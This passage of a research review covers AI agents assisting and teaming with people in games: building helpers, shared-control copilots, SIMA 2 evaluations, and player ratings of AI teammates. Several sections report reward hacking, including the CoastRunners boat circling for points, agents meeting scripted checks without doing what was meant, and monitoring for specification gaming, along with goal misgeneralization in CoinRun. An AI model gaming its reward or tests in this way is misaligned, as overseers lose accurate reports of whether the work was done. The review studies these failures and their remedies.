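After many repetitions, the agent favours the actions that the search tried most often. With a human model trained by behavioural cloning, the resulting agent built 27% of the house, and the model needed 158 actions instead of 200. The agent did as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used the policy output alone. A version trained without memory didn't help, because it couldn't take account of the human's earlier actions.

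The researchers also compared eight human models. They had recorded 18 building sessions with five people, and half of the sessions included a human helper. After ten minutes of building alone, people had finished 80% of a house on average. The cloned model that predicted best had finished 41%, and a model trained with PPO had finished 99%. A model based on piKL, which combines cloning with a search for higher reward, had finished 75%. The researchers used the piKL model to train the final agent, then compared this agent with two alternatives in 1,000 games. One alternative predicted what a person would build next and acted when it was confident. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate the human helper.

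| Helper | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house and saved the human model about 65 actions. Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained agent, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order and without being told who or what was helping. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained agent 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke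 one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones.

The imitation-trained agent had learned to help from only nine sessions with one human helper, so the study doesn't show how well imitation would work with more data. Participants also followed a fixed blueprint, whereas many Minecraft players change their plans as they build. The agent couldn't ask questions in words, so it could only build something and see whether the player left it standing.

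The agent also has to judge when to act. *MindZero* (2026) describes a task in which a helper watches a person and infers which two coloured blocks they want to put together. The helper has little left to do if it waits too long, but it can lose a lot of time if it commits too early to the wrong pair and has to correct itself.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies assistance games in which the human's preference can change every round. It gives efficient learning methods for the human and the agent that, over many rounds, bring the pair's average reward to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists think they are not.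 The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning method too, so it doesn't cover someone who is simply playing.

### Sharing the controls

A Minecraft player can ignore a poor helper and keep building, but in shared control, every action of the agent affects the character or vehicle that the player is trying to steer. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tested one way of dividing control in Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land a small spacecraft between two flags without crashing. The agent, called the copilot, receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the location of the flags. It also receives the player's key presses, and learns what they indicate about the landing site.

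The copilot estimates a value Q(a) for each action and subtracts the lowest of these values to get Q′(a). An action is good enough if

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) × Q′(best action)

From the actions that pass this test, the copilot takes the one closest to the player's input. The number α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the copilot always takes the action that it rates best, and at 1 it does whatever the player says. Suppose the craft is falling too fast and the player steers left with the main engine off:

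| Steering | Main engine | Q′ | Good enough at α = 0.6? | Settings that match the player's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Off | 2 | No | 2 |
| Left | On | 8 | Yes | 1 |
| None | Off | 3 | No | 1 |
| None | On | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Right | Off | 0 | No | 1 |
| Right | On | 6 | Yes | 0 |

With α at 0.6, an action needs a Q′ of at least 4, so the copilot steers left, as the player asked, and turns on the engine. With α at 0.9, the threshold would be 1 and the copilot would carry out the player's own choice. Reddy and colleagues keep the copilot's actions close to the player's input because people steer by watching what their actions do. If the copilot keeps overriding players, they lose this feedback and their input gets worse.

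The copilot first practised without a pilot and then learned from each person's play. Part of its reward penalised speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. The rest, given at the end, depended on whether the craft landed in the right place. Twelve people flew 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, with α set to 0.6. When they pressed nothing, the copilot took full control. The researchers had strengthened the craft's legs because people found the original game too hard.

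Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less with the copilot. Human-copilot teams also found the landing site significantly more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more. Participants found the copilot especially useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and thought it stabilized the craft so much that it slowed the descent.

Tests with simulated pilots show more clearly who benefits. One pilot played well except that it repeated its last action 85% of the time, like a person with slow reactions. The copilot raised its success rate from 15% to 29% and cut its crash rate from 75% to 19%. The copilot succeeded only 3% of the time when flying alone. Another simulated pilot signalled the direction of the landing site but never used the main engine. It succeeded 46% of the time with a copilot trained on its own habits, and at most 10% of the time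 with copilots trained with other pilots or none. This pilot did best with α at 0, while the slow pilot did best with α at about 0.5, so one setting won't suit every player.

Reddy and colleagues also tried the method with four people who had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. They rarely reached the pad on their own. With the copilot, they usually turned the camera towards the object and then let the copilot fly to the pad.

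### Helping without guessing the goal

Later copilots need less information about what the player wants. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) describes one that trains on general rewards, such as staying stable, and uses the reward for reaching the goal only to create simulated pilots. *AvE* (2020) extends Reddy and colleagues' method with a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. A player can still steer a steady spacecraft left or right, but a tumbling one will probably crash whatever the player does. Agents trained to keep empowerment high helped simulated pilots land more often.

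*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns this idea into a reward that an agent can learn from experience. The reward is high when knowing the human's action makes it much easier to predict what will happen later. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to writing code, with an assistant that fills in the predictable parts and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

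An agent of this kind doesn't need a list of goals, so it can't choose the wrong one. But it also has less incentive to finish a particular job. In Minecraft, it might clear the ground, which helps with almost any house, but have little incentive to build the chimney that this player wants.

Other researchers have returned to inferring goals, with models that know more about everyday tasks. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes copilots that learn how experts act and nudge a person's commands toward what an expert would do, but notes that they don't infer the task or plan its steps. By contrast, a robot system called CASPER uses a vision-language model to infer from a person's steering which object they want to handle and how. It confirms this intent, then carries out the whole action by itself. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* approaches the problem with a particle filter, which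 keeps many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that better predict what the person does.

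## How well do agents do what people mean?

An agent's success rate depends heavily on who or what judges success. Suppose the player in the fort has told the agent to guard the door. A program can check the game's internal state to confirm that no raider was inside at the end of the round. This check is exact and easy to repeat, but it would also pass an agent that shut a friend outside. Commercial games rarely expose their internal state, so the program may have to look for an on-screen message such as "Round won" instead. A person rating a video would notice the friend at the door, but might not know whether the player wanted to let them in. In a live session, the player knows what they wanted, but may have spent most of the round in the cellar, unable to see the door. Live sessions also differ from one another, so the test is hard to repeat.

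The SIMA Team evaluated SIMA 2 with state checks in research environments and Minecraft. In eight commercial games, a program read pop-ups and menus, and sometimes checked pixel colours or the agent's key presses. For tasks that couldn't be checked in these ways, people watched videos of the attempts. Raters don't always agree, so the team collected five ratings per video.

### Good at the test, poor with people

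*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how far these checks can disagree. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team tested its Playhouse agents on six scripted tasks: going to an object, lifting one, putting one next to another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program wrote each instruction from a template and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The team also trained one agent using rewards from these programs instead of the reward model learned from human judgements.

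That agent did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on 162 requests taken from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The paper shows the size of the gap only in a chart. Each agent attempted every request ten times, and people marked the recordings as successes or failures. The agent trained on human judgements did much better on the same requests, and in live sessions it carried out 89% of requests.

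The wording of the requests explains much of the difference. The template for placing objects always has the form "Put X next to Y", whereas people asked for "2 water swimming objects", told the agent to break a plate, or wanted a triangle of white objects near the white furniture. The researchers think the agent couldn't generalise from six kinds of instruction to this variety. Scripts also require someone to decide in advance how close counts as "next to", and an agent can learn to meet that threshold without doing what the person meant.

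In the other direction, training on human judgements roughly doubled the cloned agent's success at putting one object next to another, although the agent never received any reward from that script.

The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of judge. For example, in live sessions and on easier recorded requests, the agent that had practised with imitated instructors did as well as the one trained on replays. It did worse only on the hard recorded requests. A live session can therefore miss a real difference between agents if people happen to ask for easy things.

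### SIMA 2 in familiar and unfamiliar games

A program that checks for success by reading the screen can count accidents as successes. An agent pressing keys at random may briefly open the right menu, and a check that stops as soon as the menu appears would count this as obeying "Open the map". The SIMA Team therefore required the text to stay on the screen for several seconds where this made sense. In some tasks, the team also limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing, so a guard that reached the doorway and then wandered off would fail.

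The team also added many chains of instructions, in which each instruction arrives once the agent has completed the previous one. A chain counts as a success only if every step succeeds. If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds at 80% of single steps would complete only 33% of five-step chains, and the Playhouse agent, at 89%, would complete four requests in a row only 63% of the time. These changes made the tests harder than those the team used for SIMA 1 in 2024, so SIMA 1 scores lower on them than it did on the earlier tests.

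In the games used for training, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate and came close to that of experienced players, according to both automatic checks and human ratings. The test tasks started from saved positions that weren't in the training data, but the menus, maps and items were familiar.

Agents and people both had to work within time limits, some as short as three seconds. People tended to fail by running out of time, often because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, or the controls were fiddly. They did better without the limits. The SIMA Team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons, because agents tended to fail by exploring badly instead. Players would probably forgive a partner who is slow to open a door more readily than one who searches the wrong building.

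SIMA 2 was nearly as good as people at interacting with things and handling objects, but further behind at gathering resources and fighting. Hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, usually requires crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly. If the deer bolts, the hunter has to make split-second decisions during the chase.

SIMA 2 did worse in games it had never played. Its success rate was still more than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1's in both ASKA and Minecraft. It completed at least one task in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for SIMA 1, but this count doesn't show how reliable it was within those categories. In the story-driven game The Gunk, the researchers instructed it through the first 15 to 20 minutes and stopped there.

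For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learn a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 may therefore resemble a newcomer in the first few minutes of play, but someone who plays with it for an evening would be comparing it with a person who has already learned the game.

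Most of this ability came from the gameplay training. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite and Pro scored only 3.2% and 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Those scores come from 2025 models that had to use a screen, keyboard and mouse. In 2026, Faldor and colleagues finished Minecraft with Gemini 4 agents that wrote programs to control their characters, which avoids much of the difficulty of aiming and moving by hand. That result doesn't show how a current model would do on SIMA 2's tests, but the old scores are no longer a good guide to what such models can do in games.

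### A record score without finishing the race

An agent can have a high success rate because it has found a way to earn the reward without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal test of racing agents, assuming that the score would reflect how well they raced.

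The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it was the better racer.

DeepMind (2020) classes this as a problem of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward is the change in some measure Φ of how good the situation is:

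extra reward = γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Suppose Φ is the fraction of the course that the boat has covered, and γ is 1. A boat that finishes collects 1 in total. A boat that circles in a lagoon gains a little on one side of the circle and loses it on the other, so a full circle earns 0. The Playhouse agent's reward uses the same idea, since it is the change in estimated utility.

OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human play, asking people to judge the agent's behaviour, and learning from many similar games what players usually want. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. The Atari experiments with reward models have since partly supported this, because new judgements kept any exploits temporary.

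If an agent uses a language model, designers can also simply ask it to follow their intent. Faldor and colleagues told their Minecraft agents to pursue the objective and not to exploit flaws in the environment or its evaluation. A separate monitor, which was told to report specification gaming, compared the agents' claims with the game's record and flagged no cases. But there was only one run, and no comparison run without the instruction, so we can't tell whether the instruction made any difference.

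### The coin that the agent ignored

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

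In CoinRun training, getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn. A designer who inspected the CoinRun reward would find nothing to correct, whereas the CoastRunners reward was wrong from the start.

The success rate in CoinRun is misleading by itself, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. It is informative only when compared with the score of an agent that ignores the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignores the coin got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

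Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, keys open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. The researchers trained an agent where keys were scarce, then tested it where there were twice as many keys as chests. It often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

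It is also hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. One agent that had learned to reach a yellow line was made to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), maze agents mostly followed shape instead.

### Making the right goal worth learning

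Varying the training levels is the obvious remedy, and in CoinRun a small amount of variation helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. But in the maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

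The fort example shows why a few unusual levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible guard keeps the raiders out in 90% of rounds, whether they use the door or the window. A guard that always stands in the doorway does equally well when they use the door, but succeeds in only 10% of rounds when they use the window. If raiders use the window in one round out of 100, this guard succeeds in 89.2% of rounds overall. Learning to cover the window as well would raise that only to 90%, and training may stop before it finds such a small improvement.

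Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, train on the situations where the agent has the most to gain. They measure this by its regret:

regret = best possible return − return of the current policy

If each success counts as 1, the guard's regret is 0 in door rounds and 0.8 in window rounds. A program that looks for high regret will therefore keep choosing window rounds until the guard learns to cover the window. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't show serious goal misgeneralisation in the situations the program can choose from. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this when the situations that would reveal a wrong goal are rare enough.

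The experiments used three grid-based mazes. In the one where the cheese is usually in a corner, ordinary training went wrong unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods tested worked with 1%. These methods depend on estimating the best possible return, which is difficult because the program may never have seen anyone achieve it. In the game with keys and chests, the more flexible of the two methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from past attempts. When a separate program computed the best return exactly, which few commercial games would allow, the same method worked in all three mazes, even with only one revealing level in 100,000.

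This approach also requires a designer who can create the unusual situations and a reward that is correct in them. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* needs no reward in such situations. It keeps learning in levels where the coins have been moved, and it turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

Retraining an agent may not fully remove a wrong goal. Brown and Young trained 96 agents to fetch one object, such as a red cross, and then retrained them to fetch another. The agents still tended to favour features of their first goal, even if the second had none of them. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important to the agent and kept it from learning much about the new feature. However, the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which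 of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A designer could therefore learn a lot about an agent's goals by testing it in situations where those goals conflict, though the study used very simple mazes.

### Minecraft contests without a score

The organisers of the MineRL BASALT contests deliberately chose Minecraft tasks without a reward function, so agents received no score (*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, 2021). Entrants could use any form of feedback that a contractor who knows Minecraft could give after less than half an hour of extra instruction. In a related contest, MineRL Diamond, agents had known rewards.

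The first BASALT contest described four tasks in ordinary language. According to *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the three winning teams used very different methods and had similar overall results, but did well on different tasks. A different choice of tasks could therefore have produced a different winner. The contest also attracted fewer entries than the organisers had hoped.

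In the second contest, teams used human feedback to adapt models that already had general training. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes how people judged the results and a rating system called TrueSkill turned their judgements into a ranking. Like a chess rating, a TrueSkill rating only compares an entry with its rivals, so the winner may still have done the task badly. A rating from one contest also means little in another with different entrants.

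### Vague orders and changes of mind

Microsoft researchers found that players often leave details out of their requests when they tested a Minecraft companion based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. In *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced players gave the agent tasks of their own, such as fetching a tool or collecting wood. The agent showed a short plan before starting. If it lacked a necessary detail, it could ask one question, such as which of two pickaxes the player wanted. A program then judged each subtask using evidence from the game, such as changes in the agent's inventory.

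The agent failed at 71 of 216 subtasks, or about a third. An average task had five subtasks, so if failures were independent, only about 14% of tasks would have had none. Most players still reached their goals by rewording the request or helping the agent. Faulty code caused 24 of the failures, the largest group. Seven came from unclear meaning, and six from phrases such as "the block I'm looking at", which the agent couldn't resolve. The players learned to add coordinates and name exact tools, so part of the improvement during a session came from people adapting to the agent. The study didn't test the agent without clarifying questions, so it doesn't show how much the questions helped.

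Few public game tests seem to cover changed or withdrawn instructions. SIMA 2's chains of instructions come fairly close, but each instruction arrives only after the agent has finished the last. The mid-fight weapon switches in Horizon Forbidden West tested a changed request, but the request was a number, not a sentence. No established game test seems to cover two players giving an agent conflicting orders.

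Some tests outside games show what one could look like. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) builds on 165 tasks on realistic websites, including shopping, maps and a forum. While the agent is working, a simulated user adds to the request, revises it or takes part of it back. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a test in 22 simulated indoor scenes, where a simulated user stops a humanoid robot partway through a job and later asks it to continue. The robot has to remember the unfinished job and, when asked for a report, distinguish completed work from cancelled work.

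Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, tested agents that navigate simulated buildings. Each agent had a list of places or objects to find, received a more urgent list partway through, and then went back to the first. In a set of tasks with one interruption and familiar kinds of object, the researchers' method reached 51.7% of all targets and an older method reached 49.6%. But the older method did better on the first target after returning to the original list, by 56.1% to 49.0%, a difference that the overall rates don't show.

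Even this test is easier than following a player's instructions. The interruptions come only between targets, and the program repeats the next instruction when the agent returns to its list. A player in the fort might shout "Leave that, help me with this barrel!" while the guard is fighting, and then say "All right, carry on." The guard would have to break off safely, remember what it had been doing, and notice whether the job still made sense.

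### Results across systems

The table below also includes two results from other parts of the field: the user study of AssistanceZero (the Minecraft building assistant) and the style test of Sony's agent in Horizon Forbidden West.

| System | Who or what judged | What the agent had to do | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playhouse agent, Interactive Agents Team | The person making the requests | Household tasks and questions | Five minutes, 3.5 requests on average | 89% of requests |
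| SIMA 2 in familiar games, SIMA Team | Programs, or five people per video | Tasks such as fetching, building and fighting | One task or chain, with time limits from three seconds | About twice SIMA 1's rate and close to people's |
| SIMA 2 in Minecraft, SIMA Team | A program with access to the game's state | Fighting, mining and crafting | One task | Some success in 26 of 50 categories |
| GPT-4o companion, Mohan Doss and colleagues | A program using evidence from the game | Players' own requests in Minecraft | One live session per player, 27 subtasks on average | 67% of subtasks |
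| AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues | The players | Help build a house without being told the design | One house | 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness |
| Sony's Horizon agent, Capobianco and colleagues | A program that measured damage | Fight with a requested weapon | One fight | 98% to 100% of damage dealt as requested |

These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The Playhouse agent's 89% is a share of whole requests, while the GPT-4o companion's 67% is a share of steps. The Playhouse agent had also trained on years of recorded play in variations of the same simulated house, while the companion received whatever requests eight players thought of in an open world. The Sony agent's near-perfect score is for a choice among six weapons, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. To find out which agent understands people best, researchers would have to give them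 all the same requests in the same game and have the same people judge the results.

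## How do players receive AI teammates?

A partner can help a team score well and still be unpleasant to play with. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an agent trained with Other-Play, the method that shuffles the colours during training, with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions.

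Twenty-nine adults played three games with each partner without knowing which was which. After each game they rated statements such as "I do not trust the agent" on a seven-point scale, and at the end they compared the two partners directly. Game scores didn't differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.709), but participants clearly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight direct comparisons, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood. They were split on the eighth, which asked which partner took more mental effort.

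Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored far lower with it. One participant scored 70 of a possible 75 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

Experience made a large difference to how participants rated the Other-Play agent. The 19 who considered themselves experienced rated it lower than the ten novices did on all five statements compared, and by more than one standard deviation on four of them. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. The researchers suggest that experienced players rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Low mental effort isn't always a good sign, because some participants found this agent undemanding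 after they had given up on working with it.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, announced that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent. This overstates the findings, since novices rated the two partners about equally after their games. The study had only 29 participants, too few to rule out a modest difference in scores.

### What Hanabi players object to

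A larger study suggests that the problem was this particular agent, not learning in general. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two partners from a pool of eight. Participants rated each partner's teamwork from 0 to 35. This time SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches an agent to rely on what a hint literally reveals instead of on private codes.

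The team's score correlated only weakly with these ratings. The correlation was 0.20 when a partner that moved at random was excluded, so score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with a range of other programs had no significant relationship with its ratings. The Other-Play agent had the highest such average in the pool, but people rated it fairly low.

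Visible blunders seem to matter more than their number would suggest. Participants could press a button whenever a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% were for a card that could be identified as unplayable from the information the partner already had. The researchers also estimate that discarding cards known to be playable one percentage point more often is associated with a nine-point drop in the teamwork rating. That estimate calls for caution because it extrapolates beyond the differences between the non-random partners, which all made this mistake in at most 0.5% of their moves when playing with other programs.

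A designer could penalise blunders in training, but some moves only look like blunders. Siu and colleagues mention AlphaGo's Move 37, which observers at first took for a mistake. They suggest that a cooperative agent should avoid moves like this or explain them beforehand.

### Warmth and competence

People also judge whether a partner means well. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* using Coins, a game in which two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Each player can always gain by taking the nearest coin, but both do better if they leave each other's coins alone.

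The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a selfish agent, rewarded only for its own points, and a prosocial one, rewarded for its partner's points as well. They then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves with random ones. The warmth score combined participants' ratings of how "warm" and "well-intentioned" each agent seemed, and the competence score combined their ratings of how "competent" and "intelligent" it seemed.

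| Study | Participants | How they showed a preference | Odds ratio for warmth | Odds ratio for competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | Rated which of two agents they preferred | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 99 | The same, with rules under which nobody could lose points | 2.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 301 | Chose to play again with the agent or alone | 2.10 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.10 means each extra unit of warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.10. One extra unit would give someone who was equally likely to stay or leave about a 68% chance of staying. A ratio below 1 for competence means people preferred agents that seemed less competent. In the third study, impressions of warmth and competence predicted people's choices better than scores did, explaining 24% of the variation by one measure, compared with 10%.

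The result for competence surprised the researchers. It may be partly because a less skilled agent takes fewer of the participant's coins, but the effect remained in the first two studies after the researchers accounted for participants' scores. Coins also differs from most team games because a player can gain by hurting their partner. One participant said of a selfish agent, "Almost felt like he was taunting me", while some felt guilty about taking coins from the prosocial ones. In Hanabi, both players share one score, so a partner can't be selfish in this way, and skill may matter more.

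### Capture the Flag

Strong agents can also make a good impression. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Thirty agents learned from the screen image and game points by playing with and against one another on constantly changing maps.

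Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in five tournaments. Each person played seven games in randomly matched teams, sometimes with another person and sometimes with an agent. Players didn't know which teammates were agents, and they couldn't communicate. The agents won more often than people, and a team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two people.

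According to Google DeepMind (2019), participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This finding comes from the company's own brief summary of its survey. The human players were strangers who couldn't talk during the game, so the agents weren't compared with friends talking over headsets. The agents were also very strong players, so some of the praise may reflect the pleasure of winning.

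Training agents to win can remove behaviour that a human might like. About midway through training, the agents often followed a teammate around, which may feel companionable. They had mostly stopped by the end, apparently because it wasn't the best way to win.

Players have rated how "collaborative" agents were in Capture the Flag, how "warm" they were in Coins and how good they were at teamwork in Hanabi. These ratings measure different qualities, so the results are hard to compare. To address this, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops general questionnaires from three studies with 409 participants. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

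### Rewarding the agent for helping

Designers can train agents for both winning and players' enjoyment when the two differ. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using Honor of Kings, the Tencent game whose agents can accept or decline players' map signals. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most popular goal, ahead of victory, was a high MVP score, the game's rating of a player's own performance. Taking part in more of the action, having more highlight moments and collecting more resources also made the top five.

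The obvious method is to add the player's success at these goals to the agent's reward. Gao and colleagues tested this with a model of a human player, and the agent learned to follow its partner around for the entire match. Its win rate fell so far that they didn't test it with people. This reward fails because a good player achieves many goals unaided, and the agent gets credit for them even if it only stood nearby.

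Their own method, reinforcement learning from human gain, subtracts what the player would probably have achieved anyway:

1. An agent that already plays well, but was trained only to win, plays many matches with a human model. A network learns to predict how far the player will achieve their goals from each situation. This prediction is the baseline, V_H(s).
2. A copy of the agent then continues training with the human model. After each action, the program compares the player's later results, G_H, with the baseline: gain = G_H − V_H(s).
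3. A second network learns the average gain in each situation, counting only actions whose gain was positive.
4. The agent becomes more or less likely to repeat the action according to A + α × (gain − average positive gain). Here A is the action's advantage for winning the match, and α sets how much the player's goals count. The researchers set α to 2.

In the baseline, therefore, the player's teammates play well but make no special effort to help, which is a fairer comparison than a player left alone.

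Suppose the player in the fort wants to strike down raiders personally, and would strike down four with an ordinary guard. If the guard's two helpful actions are equally common, the average positive gain is 1.5:

| What the guard does | Raiders the player strikes down | Gain | Gain minus average positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pins raiders at the door for the player | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Bars the window so that more raiders use the door | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
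| Follows the player without helping | 4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Strikes the raiders first | 3 | −1 | −2.5 |

The guard gets no credit for following the player, and even the weaker form of help counts against it because a better form was available. If pinning the raiders slightly reduces the chance of holding the fort, with A at −0.3, the total is −0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so training still favours pinning them. Half of the agent's training matches had no human model, to keep it from forgetting how to win.

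### What it cost and what players thought

The same 30 people then tested the agents. Half ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, without knowing whether these were the original agents or the ones trained to help. After each match, they rated their experience from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), with 3 meaning about as good as playing with human teammates.

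| Measure | Top 1%, trained only to win | Top 1%, trained to help | Top 30%, trained only to win | Top 30%, trained to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlight moments | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
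| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players won slightly less often with the helpful agents but enjoyed the matches much more. Players in the top 30% earned higher MVP scores with them than players in the top 1% did with the original agents. One participant in the top 1% said the agent "frequently helps me do what I want to do". In one match, the helpful agent left a monster's resources for the player, whereas the original agent competed for them.

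The drop in wins with the helpful agent is uncertain. If each group split its matches evenly between the two kinds of agent, it played about 150 with each, and a gap of four or five percentage points could easily arise by chance. But the helpful agent also won slightly less often with the human model over 10,000 games per agent, so the drop is probably real. The gains in the ratings are too large to explain by chance.

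The ratings also call for caution because the agents trained on goals that these same participants had voted for, and participants were told in the instructions that their teammates would help them with individual goals. Someone who cares only about winning might prefer the original agent. To accommodate such differences, Gao and colleagues describe a setting that makes the agent help with the player's goals only when it rates its team's position above a chosen threshold, and otherwise concentrate on winning. In simulation, raising the threshold increased the win rate but lowered the human model's results on its own goals. The researchers suggest setting the threshold according to what people prefer.

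### AI teammates in commercial games

GT Sophy, Sony's racing agent in Gran Turismo 7, was trained with reinforcement learning and released to players. Players race against it, so its reception is weak evidence of how they would like it as a teammate. A driver may enjoy a fast, aggressive rival but wouldn't want a partner that takes every corner for itself. Sony's newer coachable agents can change how closely they approach other cars, but their published Gran Turismo results measure driving, not players' enjoyment.

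In November 2025, Ubisoft showed Teammates, a prototype shooter in which players direct AI squadmates by voice. The company presents it as an experiment with generative AI, but we can't tell from that description whether reinforcement learning shaped any of the squadmates' behaviour. Tencent has also added AI teammates to its mobile shooter Peacekeeper Elite. The Honor of Kings study doesn't show how players receive them, because it tested research agents in a different kind of game.

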